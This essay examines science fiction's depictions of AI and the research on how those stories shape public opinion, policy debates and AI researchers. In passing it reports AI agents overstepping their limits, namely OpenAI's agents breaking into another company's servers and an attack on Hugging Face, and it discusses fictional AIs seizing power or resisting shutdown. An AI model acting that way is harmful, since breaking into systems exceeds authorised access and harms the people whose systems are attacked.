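For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to choose 115 AIs from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored each AI on qualities such as how friendly it is to humans and how far it acts as part of a crowd. They then used statistical analysis to divide the AIs into four types.

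| Type | Examples | Number | Friendliness (0 to 1) | Acting in a crowd (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Astro Boy, several of Asimov's robots | 46 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Buddy | HAL, the warplane Yukikaze | 26 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet, Wintermute | 25 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Machine | KEIGI-1, from Kōbō Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* | 18 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The average friendliness of all 115 is about 0.73, which is surprisingly high for a genre that many people associate with the Terminator. The crowd scores average only about 0.11, so the lone machine seems typical. Buddies, which work alongside people, have the lowest friendliness score, though the differences between types weren't statistically significant. Osawa and colleagues note that some buddies go out of control when human orders put them in a dilemma.

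A friendly machine can still be dangerous. Williamson's humanoids want only to look after people, so a reader could reasonably give them full marks for friendliness. The genre could therefore have a high average friendliness score even if many of its machine guardians are disastrous.

Osawa and colleagues also chose their sample for variety. When several AIs were alike, they kept only the original, so the sample would contain one HAL even if fifty later novels had copied him. The sample is therefore a good catalogue of the genre's ideas but a poor measure of how often novelists use each one.

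The sample is mostly prose. Osawa and colleagues list 93 of the works as first released as novels, 12 as comics, seven as films and three as plays. They had no separate category for short stories, so the "novels" include some, such as R. A. Lafferty's "Hog-Belly Honey". Japan accounts for 55 works and the United States for 52, but Britain for only three, which is low given that Banks and Clarke were British.

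In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) analysed almost 100 recent science fiction works. They also interviewed technologists and writers and held a workshop. They aimed to move beyond the familiar killer robot to problems that policymakers might soon face, not to measure how often such robots appear.

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, draws on discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts rather than on a sample of stories. It describes popular stories in the English-speaking West as preoccupied with human-shaped machines and as either far too optimistic or melodramatically gloomy. Cave and Dihal were on the team that produced the report, so its agreement with their survey about the importance of control isn't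 independent confirmation.

The report lists some exceptions to the human-shaped machine, all from prose: Heinlein's Mike, Banks's Minds, Chiang's digients and the vast apparatus in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". As the Royal Society points out, films need bodies on screen, and studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. A novelist can put a mind in a telephone exchange at no extra cost. Complaints about "AI in fiction" that rest mainly on films are therefore probably less true of novels.

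### What a plot needs

Novels share some of the limits of films because both need a plot. According to the Royal Society, storytelling favours conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. This may partly explain why people can describe bad AI futures more vividly than good ones.

A conflict is easier to follow with one opponent. Readers can fear HAL or grow fond of Mike because each has a name, a voice and a memory of earlier events. A novelist writing about the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have to replace the main characters every few days. Even Simmons, who portrays a whole TechnoCore, has one AI, Ummon, explain what the others are doing.

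Many stories also begin with an awakening. The critic Jo Lindsay Walton (not the Jo Walton who wrote the Thessaly novels) notes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* how often fiction about AI has a clear "before" and "after", separated by a technological breakthrough. An awakening is useful because it turns a piece of equipment into a character and gives the plot a starting point. Developers of real systems, however, release successive versions, each a bit more capable than the last, so it is hard to identify a moment of awakening.

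Once the machine is a character, it needs motives that readers can follow. Peter Watts tried hard to avoid this in his story "Malak" (2010), about an armed drone called Azrael that turns on its own commanders. He keeps reminding readers that Azrael feels nothing and wouldn't know itself in a mirror. Yet, as Walton shows, the drone is also "uncertain" and lets an impostor "think it has succeeded". Nearly all ordinary verbs for action imply a mind, and Walton argues that a writer who cancelled every such metaphor would fill the story with caveats.

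A story also has to give its human characters something to do, and it has to end, so the genre favours a decisive human act. Gladstone destroys the farcasters in *The Fall of Hyperion*, and 3Jane speaks the password in *Neuromancer*. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes, and each result has its own ending. A real committee might well have asked for another report and met again in three weeks, while OpenBrain went on using Agent-4. Readers would not have noticed that the delay was also a decision, and possibly a fatal one.

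### What the plots leave out

Some dangers have none of these features. Suppose a city council follows a computer's advice on 60 per cent of its decisions this year and 63 per cent next year. At that rate it will follow the advice on nearly everything in about thirteen years, without a meeting at which anyone agrees to hand over power. Asimov wrote about this kind of loss in "The Evitable Conflict", but he had to add a mystery about surplus steel to give his characters something to discuss. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people learn to put up with one small fault after another in the machine that keeps them alive, but the story still ends with the machine's collapse.

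Competition between companies is hard to dramatise for a similar reason. If ten companies each cut a week of safety testing because the others might, all become less careful but none is the villain. *AI 2027* shows some of this pressure, but it reduces the race to one American company and one Chinese company.

Regulation that works is even rarer. In *Neuromancer*, the Turing police serve the plot as an obstacle for Wintermute to overcome. If an inspector had found the fault in Prime Intellect and made Lawrence fix it before the demonstration, everyone would have been better off, but Williams would have had little story left to tell. *Dune* does have an effective ban, but the struggle to impose it ends long before the story starts.

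Dull technical failure is perhaps the hardest to turn into a plot. The Royal Society (2017) pointed out in a blog post that real AI includes systems that help doctors detect breast cancer and emergency services respond to floods. If an update made a hospital's program miss slightly more tumours, the update could kill more people than HAL does, but a character could not be sure in any single case that the program was to blame.

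Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories they thought were missing. The scholars came from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. They complained that the usual stories treat AI either as a threat or as a magic solution to everything. They blamed Hollywood and science fiction, as well as technology companies, which have products to sell.

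The scholars wanted more stories about what AI was already doing in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting. One observed that neither storytellers nor most of the public spend much time in these places. Another accepted that many of the stories would be "boring". More than half wanted stories about AI as an aid to art and music, and they also suggested health care, teaching and the climate.

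One of the scientists tested stories about AI by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing if they still made sense. A story about software that wants to be a real boy fails this test. The pancake robot story passes easily, and HAL's does better than one might expect, since another scientist described his murders as "an error of specification" in which the system ranked the mission above the crew.

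Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. Nearly all the participants thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said the same of human-level AI. But six years later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers, so some of what these experts considered a distraction had become ordinary, though alarming, news.

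Walton, who looked mainly at short science fiction from about the last ten years, found strangely little in it about how current AI works. Writers still ask whether machines can feel, love or rebel, as they did in the twentieth century. Walton says they neglect growing inequality, biased decisions, surveillance, the loss of skills, and the energy that AI consumes. A story about a robot uprising can't easily convey such harms, because an uprising threatens everyone, while these harms fall much more heavily on some people than on others.

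There are exceptions, though many of them call the technology "the algorithm" or "the platform" rather than AI. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), a man tirelessly uploads pictures of petty crime so that a computer will send more police to his area. The computer never becomes conscious and has no secret plan. The story works because Oram gives his character something to do, which is easier in a few pages about one neighbourhood than in a novel about a whole society.

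### Stories as evidence

These gaps matter more if readers let stories influence their forecasts, and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival that they probably do. If films and novels influence what seems realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story, a tendency he called good-story bias. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and without anything to replace it. Such an extinction would be less fun to watch than a war in which heroes defeat robot soldiers, but it may be much more likely.

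The bias can be large even if writers themselves have sound judgement. Suppose they think up ten sudden revolts for every ninety slow declines, and that these happen to be the right proportions. If half of the revolts make a publishable novel but only one in fifty of the declines does, readers get 5 novels about revolts and 1.8 about declines. Nearly three-quarters of the novels are then about a danger that accounts for a tenth of the real risk. (The figures are invented.)

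The genre's bias towards exciting stories doesn't mean people should worry less about AI. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed think these stories distract from everyday harms, while Bostrom thinks they distract from a catastrophe that nobody gets a chance to fight. Both could be right about the bias, but it can't settle which of the neglected dangers deserves more attention. A danger also isn't unlikely just because it would make a good thriller, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

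Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a 2007 essay about what he called generalising from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe these stories but argued as though the events had happened, so the discussion started from whatever a writer had found exciting. He also pointed out that a forecaster can say "I don't know", while a storyteller has to fill in the details, which make the story more vivid but less likely to come true.

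This objection is sound, and it applies to hopeful stories as much as to frightening ones. Trusting an AI because Mike was loyal is the same mistake as fearing one because of Skynet. A writer can still use a story to explain an argument that has other support, as Yudkowsky later did with Sable.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, sees fictional AI mainly as a dramatic device and a metaphor for human and social problems. In her view, stories make machines human-like or all-powerful because the drama requires it, and readers who take this literally get a distorted idea of the technology. She thinks the real risks come from governments and corporations that use AI to score, nudge, exploit and watch people.

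Heffernan (2023) is harsher, arguing in *Orga is not Mecha* that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world. She traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence back to fiction. That may be partly true as history, since Good said in 1965 that hardly anybody outside science fiction was discussing how to control such a machine, but an idea that started in fiction can still be correct.

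Hermann's approach suits some works much better than others. *R.U.R.* makes more sense as a play about forced labour than as a prediction, which is also how Dihal reads it. But Williams wrote a commentary on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* about how real AI might go wrong, and Hogan built a novel around a test of an off switch. A reader who treats these machines only as metaphors will miss what Williams and Hogan were trying to work out. Hermann's list of real risks was also incomplete, since nobody at OpenAI was using the agents to attack Hugging Face.

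Many scholars of science fiction would defend it on different grounds, which Walton sets out in order to dispute. On this view, a story brings a fear into the open, where people can reason about it together. They may dismiss the fear as groundless, or find that one that sounded too silly to discuss is better founded than they thought.

The argument over Sable is an example. Clara Collier could object to the assumption of a sudden leap in ability partly because the story shows the leap happening in a single night. The assumption might have been harder to spot in a page of general warnings. The Royal Society gives an example from nuclear power. Some people at its workshops had the impression that frightening stories about the technology had helped make the industry take safety seriously from early on.

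Walton replies that a story's author decides what is true in it, so the story can make a mistake look like a fact. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model holds complete copies of all the writing it has been given. Real models generally don't, though they can sometimes repeat passages from their training texts word for word. Many readers already believe that models store complete copies, and the story gives them no reason to doubt it. Walton compares recent science fiction about AI to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field and keeps correcting people who have.

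How the public reasons about a story therefore depends on what it already knows. Collier knew enough about AI to compare Sable with real research. Someone who has learned about AI only from novels can check whether a plot is consistent, but not whether its machine resembles anything a company could build.

### Friends and tools in Japan

People who find English-language fiction too hostile to AI often point to Japan. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. The report says that Japanese fiction shows AI more often as a friend or tool than as a slave or servant. One of the scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed said that people in Japan simply don't share the Western fear of robots.

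Comparing Japan's Doraemon with America's Terminator is unfair to both countries, because Doraemon comes from a comic for children and the Terminator from a violent film for adults. WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot in the American children's film, would be a better match for Doraemon. Astro Boy, another of the report's examples, is friendly, but his maker rejects him, as Frankenstein rejects his creature, and sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow like a real child.

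"Friend or tool" also combines the two things that an argument about control and partnership most needs to separate. The report's third example is Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic. It has no will of its own and obeys whoever holds the remote control, so the hero, a boy detective, has to keep criminals from getting hold of it. *Carbon Zero* has the same problem, but with a technology boss instead of a boy detective.

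Japanese novels for adults are more varied. In Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a forecasting computer simulates its inventor, and the simulation condemns him to death because he can't accept the predicted future. In Chōhei Kambayashi's *Yukikaze*, a fighter pilot gradually learns to accept the decisions of his aircraft, whose mind is nothing like his. Their relationship is closer to partnership, though Osawa and colleagues value the novel mainly as a study of how people and machines can share a decision in extreme conditions.

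They are most enthusiastic about *Beatless*, by Satoshi Hase, who is one of them. In its world, machines have overtaken people, and the heroine, Lacia, is the pleasant, humanlike robot through which an AI that runs much of society deals with people. She and other machines "hack" people by using their responses to things like gender. The robot is a friend, and her friendliness makes it hard to tell who is in charge.

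Osawa and colleagues scored 55 works from Japan and 52 from America, so their data could be used for a proper test of whether machines in Japanese works are friendlier. But the friendliness averages for their four types combine the two countries, so they can't answer that question. Even separate averages would need care, since Japanese experts chose the American works and may have picked the ones that mattered most in Japan. The researchers warn that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

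*Imagining AI* (2023), an essay collection edited by Cave and Dihal, covers stories from many more countries. In their chapter on Japan, the anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White write about engineers who want to build robots with "heart", and about the politics behind claims that Japan is different. Robot companies have a commercial interest in the idea that their customers are naturally fond of robots. Japan's famous friendly robots are weak evidence that its novelists prefer partnership to control.

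### Chinese stories

Walton found that several of the most striking exceptions to science fiction's neglect of machine learning came from Chinese writers. The best known is probably *AI 2041* (2021), by the novelist Chen Qiufan and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China. Chen's stories cover subjects such as faked videos, self-driving cars and an insurance system that monitors its customers, and Lee follows each story with an essay on the technology. Walton thinks Lee's confidence in technical solutions smothers many of the doubts that Chen raises. The book therefore contains both a cautious framing and an optimistic one, and the optimistic one always comes last.

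In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, Nummi suggests that Chinese writers may offer the rest of the world alternative stories about AI. The thesis covers two works. In Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", a lonely woman lives with robot companions and, in a second strand, Alan Turing confides in a talking machine. The other, by Fei Dao, is about a robot that tells tall stories. Neither sounds much like *The Terminator*. But both appealed to the same translator, the American writer Ken Liu, so they can't represent a whole country's fiction.

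The tradition is also much older than these examples. Yan Wu's chapter in *Imagining AI* follows Chinese stories of artificial minds from antiquity to the 1980s. One of the earliest is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book at least sixteen hundred years old. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu with an artificial man who sings and dances, then winks at the king's concubines. The king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi, who takes the performer apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king tests it by removing the organs one at a time, and finds that it can't speak without its heart. This single inspection satisfies him, and he takes the artificial man home.

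## What the stories do to public understanding

A story about AI can change what people can imagine, what they expect, what they fear, and which policies they support. It can have one of these effects without the others. A woman who has seen *The Terminator* might picture a robot uprising in detail but think it will never happen. She might feel uneasy about robots anyway, and want a ban on armed drones for an unrelated reason, such as the risk to civilians.

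If people who watch a lot of science fiction are more worried about AI, the films may have worried them, or worried people may be more likely to watch such films. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations because the researchers decide at random who sees what. But most research on what the public thinks about AI consists of surveys and interviews, and nearly all the research on stories is about films and television.

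Films are worth studying because many people learn about AI from them. In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, and 42 per cent from television reports. Only 13 per cent mentioned their own experience with AI products, a figure that would surely be higher now. Books weren't among the five most common sources.

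### The imagination gap

The best evidence on imagination comes from *Envisioning AI futures*, a Budapest study by Vicsek and Pinter (2026). They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject or worked in IT. They spoke to 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

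Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student really expected.

Students described bad AI futures vividly but good ones only vaguely, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap. The bad futures included wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines, and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Descriptions of good futures were mostly shorter, such as better healthcare or robots that cook and wash the dishes. One student started from robot vacuum cleaners and imagined a whole house that worked that way.

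The bad futures also involved much bigger changes. Society had collapsed or had new rulers, while most of the good futures were much like today, except that people had less housework. One student imagined an "almost idyllic coexistence" in which robots are there "to serve and help us". These robots are servants, even though "coexistence" suggests partnership. People who can't picture any other good arrangement will find it hard to say what they would want from a machine as capable as Webmind.

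Vicsek and Pinter think the students lacked stories to work from. The only science fiction that students explicitly used to describe a good future was *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and these are strange choices. The medical machines in *Elysium* are on a space station reserved for the rich, and the AI companion in *Her* eventually leaves. Some students seem to have borrowed the pleasant part of a film and left out the trouble.

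All three are films, and the students' examples don't include Banks's mostly contented Culture. The gap may therefore reflect which stories have become famous more than what writers have imagined.

The interviews can't establish that fiction caused the gap, because they had no comparison group of students who grew up without these films. Bad futures may be easier to describe anyway, since one serious failure is enough for a disaster, while a good society needs many things to work at once. Researchers could test this by asking similar students about a technology that rarely appears in films, such as better batteries. If the students described good and bad futures equally well, films would be a more convincing explanation.

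People with no exposure to the films would be hard to find. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the plots from friends or from jokes online. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it influenced someone, since people now commonly use *The Terminator* to refer to dangerous machines. But a survey that compares viewers with non-viewers will miss whatever the non-viewers have picked up second-hand.

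To close the gap, Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention a contest for stories set in a plausible and happy 2045, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. They warn that a future described as good for everyone may mostly suit rich countries or technology companies, and they think the results will have little influence if only experts hear about them.

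### What people expect

Most of these students did not expect the disasters they described so well, although Bostrom's good-story bias would have led them to. They thought the worst futures were improbable, or at least a hundred to two hundred years away. They were more inclined to expect the dull good futures, in which robots help around the house.

The students reached this view partly because they made allowances for drama, which several said films need to attract an audience. But only six of the 60 said science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two said it was highly realistic. The most common view was that films exaggerate real problems. Students therefore rejected the robot war but thought that a milder version of the problem behind it, such as losing control of machines or depending on them too much, might be real.

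This is a sensible way to treat fiction, but it works only if people know how much to discount. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people can dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A few students had become more favourable to AI because they found the films so one-sided. The attack on Hugging Face came about seventeen months after the last interview. It fell short of an uprising, but it was roughly the milder version that many of the students would have considered possible, and it happened much sooner than a century from now.

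The students in the second group relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and the group talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Students in the first group often assumed that AI wouldn't match human creativity for a long time, if ever, but this belief had almost disappeared in the second. Some students thought the new systems made the films look more realistic, and others thought the systems showed how exaggerated the films were.

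Using AI may have caused these changes, but the second group had also lived through two years of news about it. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students in one city can't represent a country. Their study is more useful for showing that what people imagine about AI can differ from what they expect to happen. A survey that asked only "What comes to mind when you think of AI?" would have made these students look far more pessimistic than they were.

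### Fear and support for AI

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed a representative sample of the British public on eight common ideas about AI, Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. Only 42 per cent of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it meant robots. The ideas they knew best were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people.

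The British public felt more concern than excitement about six of the eight ideas. The exceptions were that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer. Scholars also describe two of the other ideas as hopes, that AI might become the perfect friend and that it might provide smarter weapons, but the public found both more worrying than exciting.

The survey can't show where these feelings came from. People were reacting to one sentence each time. The one about uprising was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, which could alarm someone who had never seen a film about it.

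Films can't be the whole explanation, because feelings about AI vary between countries. When Kelley and colleagues asked people what emotions AI brought to mind, 33 per cent of Canadians gave a worried answer but only 9 per cent of Indians did, though Indians have seen plenty of dangerous robots in both Indian and Hollywood films. The comparison is rough, since the Indian sample was younger and probably more urban than the country, and survey companies find that people on Indian panels are especially likely to give answers they think are welcome.

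*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults, on whether images and words can change attitudes. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some both claims, and the rest neither. Each person also saw either no picture or one of three sets of pictures. One set showed the Siri logo and an Amazon speaker, another showed two friendly robots, and the third showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a villain from the Marvel films.

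They then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. People who read the hopeful claim averaged 2.59, and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the hopeful claim would be more supportive about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no claim.

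The pictures made no clear difference on their own but mattered a little in combination with the words. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful claim with Siri and the speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening claim with the movie villains.

Because Bingaman and colleagues assigned the words and pictures at random, these small effects are causal. But the experiment used a picture of a Terminator rather than a film, and most Americans had already known about the Terminator for years. One more reminder mostly didn't change their minds, but the experiment couldn't measure how the films had already influenced them.

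For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the same team (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues) interviewed 1,205 of the March survey's respondents again that autumn. In March, they had asked how often each person watched science fiction films and shows, followed technology news, and talked about technology with friends or family. They wanted to know whether these habits predicted how support for AI would change over the next six months.

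Watching science fiction didn't predict any change overall. In March, the researchers had also asked people what they first thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", and about one in ten mentioned science fiction. These people were about as supportive of AI as everyone else, once the researchers allowed for differences such as education and politics.

An average effect of zero can still hide effects that cancel out, as it would if watching science fiction raised support among half of viewers and lowered it by the same amount among the other half. Brewer and colleagues found some signs of this. Among people who followed technology news closely, their model predicted support of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who hardly watched any. But among the regular viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who hardly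 ever did.

The researchers suggest that news about AI, which was mostly favourable in 2020, helped viewers see the menacing films as exaggerated. They also suggest that people prefer to talk about the menacing films, so conversation makes viewers more negative. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses because the researchers didn't record any conversations. These two patterns and a third, which combined news and talk, together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later views.

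Following people over time is better than asking them once, because the researchers could account for how each person felt at the start. But some other difference between fans who talk about technology and fans who don't could still explain the results. The two studies also began with the same 1,936 people, so they aren't independent.

### Killer robots and the law

Whether films influence opinion matters a good deal in the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons reply that this is scaremongering and that the public got its fears from films. Public opinion has some legal weight because the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss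 and colleagues, 2024) explains that campaigners use opinion polls to argue that autonomous weapons violate the clause.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the accusation of scaremongering in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in an article for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and shows they had seen from a list. Some people read about "killer robots" and others read a more neutral description. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their views on the weapons.

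Across the whole sample, neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder made a difference. People who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and this difference was larger among those who answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded in Good Authority that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of real worries about them, and that stories about killer robots strongly affect only devoted fans.

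The first part of this conclusion is reasonable, though most people surely knew about robot killers before the survey, as they did in the experiment with pictures. The word "affect" is too strong for the finding about fans, because nobody assigned them to watch the films, and whatever made them fans may also have made them suspicious of the weapons. There is better evidence that reminding fans of the films increased their opposition, because the order of the questions was random. But devoted fans were only a small part of the 1,000 people, so this result needs repeating with more of them.

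Bode and colleagues asked people directly whether stories had influenced them. Their online survey, in December 2022 and January 2023, covered just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. It described four kinds of story about AI in war: AI gives its makers better weapons, rises up against them, makes people question what it means to be human, or becomes a companion and guardian.

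The story about better weapons was the best known in all four countries, and the one people most often said had influenced their thinking. The uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. In Japan, 34 per cent said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India. When people wrote about AI in their own words, many, especially Americans, worried that it would malfunction or that the wrong people would use it, a worry closer to *Carbon Zero* than to *The Terminator*.

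Bode and colleagues also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57 per cent said yes, as did 51 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in France, while 51 per cent in Japan were unsure. (Their conclusion counts France among the countries where most people said yes, which contradicts the 39 per cent figure.) But when they asked people to explain how, "I don't know" was the most common kind of answer in every country, from 42 per cent in the United States to 76 per cent in Japan.

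People aren't very good at knowing what has influenced them. The students in Budapest who denied any influence but kept mentioning films may have underestimated it, while someone who reports an influence in a survey but can't give an example may have overestimated it. Bode and colleagues didn't design their survey to measure cause, and they accept that they can't say how far popular culture has affected anyone's view of regulation. Most of the people who wanted regulation didn't mention popular culture.

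One French respondent gave a specific explanation, writing that Asimov's three laws already regulate robots and that it was distressing to see the military lobby ready to break them. The laws are fictional, so in this case a written story seems to have influenced someone's view of policy.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Many scholars, including several whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed, believe that stories about catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews with students support this, because the students talked readily about conscious machines and the collapse of civilisation but much less about problems such as biased algorithms, especially before ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the students had been asked to describe a very negative future, and hardly anyone would answer that with a biased hiring program, even if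 it bothered them a lot.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI does now, in three online experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 participants altogether. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

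The claim assumes that people's concern is limited, so more of it for one danger leaves less for another. These experiments suggest that it isn't, but time is. If a parliamentary committee has ten hours for AI and spends eight on extinction, it has two left for everything else, even if its members care about both. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worried about, not how committees or newspapers divide their time.

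Their texts were headlines, and a novel might affect readers differently. Someone who reads Sable or Colossus spends ten hours thinking about catastrophe, and may then look for more books like it. Or the novel may make its reader more curious about AI in general, including the kind that screens job applications.

### What is known about novels

Few experiments have been done on written fiction about AI, and those few are small. In one, published by Martina Mara and Markus Appel in 2015, 75 people met the Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for limbs. Some first read a short science fiction story, some read an ordinary leaflet about the robot, and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did.

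Fiction can therefore make people more comfortable with a machine as well as more afraid of it, but being comfortable with a machine isn't the same as judging it well. People who had read a charming story about HARLIE might also feel at ease with him, but they would be no better at noticing what he left out of his sales pitch.

The effects of a single story may also wear off. In a 2020 study, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues had people read short stories about climate change. The stories slightly changed some of the readers' beliefs, but the researchers could no longer detect the changes a month later. A novel's effects might last longer because it takes longer to read, but that is a guess.

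Novels may also influence the public mainly through films. In the American survey from March 2020, 35 people said they first thought of *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* and ten named HAL or *2001*. Brewer and colleagues put *I, Robot* in the same category as Will Smith, the star of the 2004 film, so at least some of the 15 probably didn't get it from Asimov's book. The film does keep one of his ideas, since its central computer seizes power to protect people. But someone who remembers the robots fighting in the streets may have forgotten why they fought. The survey asked only about films and shows, and Brewer and colleagues leave books to future research.

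A proper experiment on novels would be expensive but not difficult to design. Researchers could recruit adults who hadn't read the books and randomly assign them to read *Colossus*, *All Systems Red*, a novel without any AI in it, or an essay that made the argument of *Colossus* without a story. If the essay changed people's minds as much as *Colossus* did, the argument alone would explain the novel's effect.

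To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the hopeful and frightening claims about AI, the researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or 2,160 in total. They would have to recruit 2,880 to allow for a quarter of the participants dropping out. They would also have to keep surveying people who gave up on their book halfway. If the readers who disliked *Colossus* were missing from the results, those left would be people who enjoy that sort of novel, and the groups would no longer be random.

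The researchers should measure all four effects separately, soon after people finish reading and again six months later. They could ask each reader to describe a good future and a bad one, then have someone who doesn't know which book the person read count the details. They could also ask how likely it is that, in the next ten years, an AI will resist being switched off, and how much this worries the reader. Policy questions could cover requiring off switches, giving AI systems legal rights, and banning superintelligence, since readers of *Colossus* and *All Systems Red* might come to opposite conclusions.

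Researchers should also test whether readers understand the alignment problem any better, which none of the studies of films did. For example, they could ask what might go wrong if a hospital rewarded a scheduling program for keeping its waiting list short. A reader who has only learned to fear machines might say that the program could turn against the doctors. One who understands value misalignment should notice that it could shorten the list by turning patients away.

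## What the novels did to people who build and govern AI

Nobody is going to run a randomized experiment on how novels affect the people who run AI companies or write AI policy. The evidence is mostly what these people have said about their own reading, which is easy to overinterpret. An engineer who names her computer HAL has borrowed a name, and if she went into robotics because she loved Asimov, he inspired her. But to show that a novel changed a decision, one has to show that she would have decided differently without it.

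### Twenty researchers and their books

*Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018) described studies of how computer scientists use science fiction as scarce and based mostly on scattered anecdotes. The literary scholars Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard have since interviewed 20 AI researchers working in Britain about what they read for pleasure. The two scholars call their paper, *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study.

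One researcher in *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) said Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to work in cognitive robotics and become a real Susan Calvin. Another, who worked on networks, said *Neuromancer* hadn't given the team its research ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. When the researchers talked about the societies their work might lead to, they mentioned Banks's Culture and Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars. They also read outside science fiction, and one who builds systems that deal with emotion said Agatha Christie had helped her understand how people behave.

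One major research centre has named two of its common areas after Asimov and Banks. A researcher there came to their novels through her job, because she took the names as a hint that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such shared reading may exclude some people, particularly if most of the books are by white British and American men.

Dillon says that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be shaky. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in a story. One of the clearest cases of a story changing what an AI researcher did had nothing to do with AI. Clarke's fiction inspired Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a space elevator.

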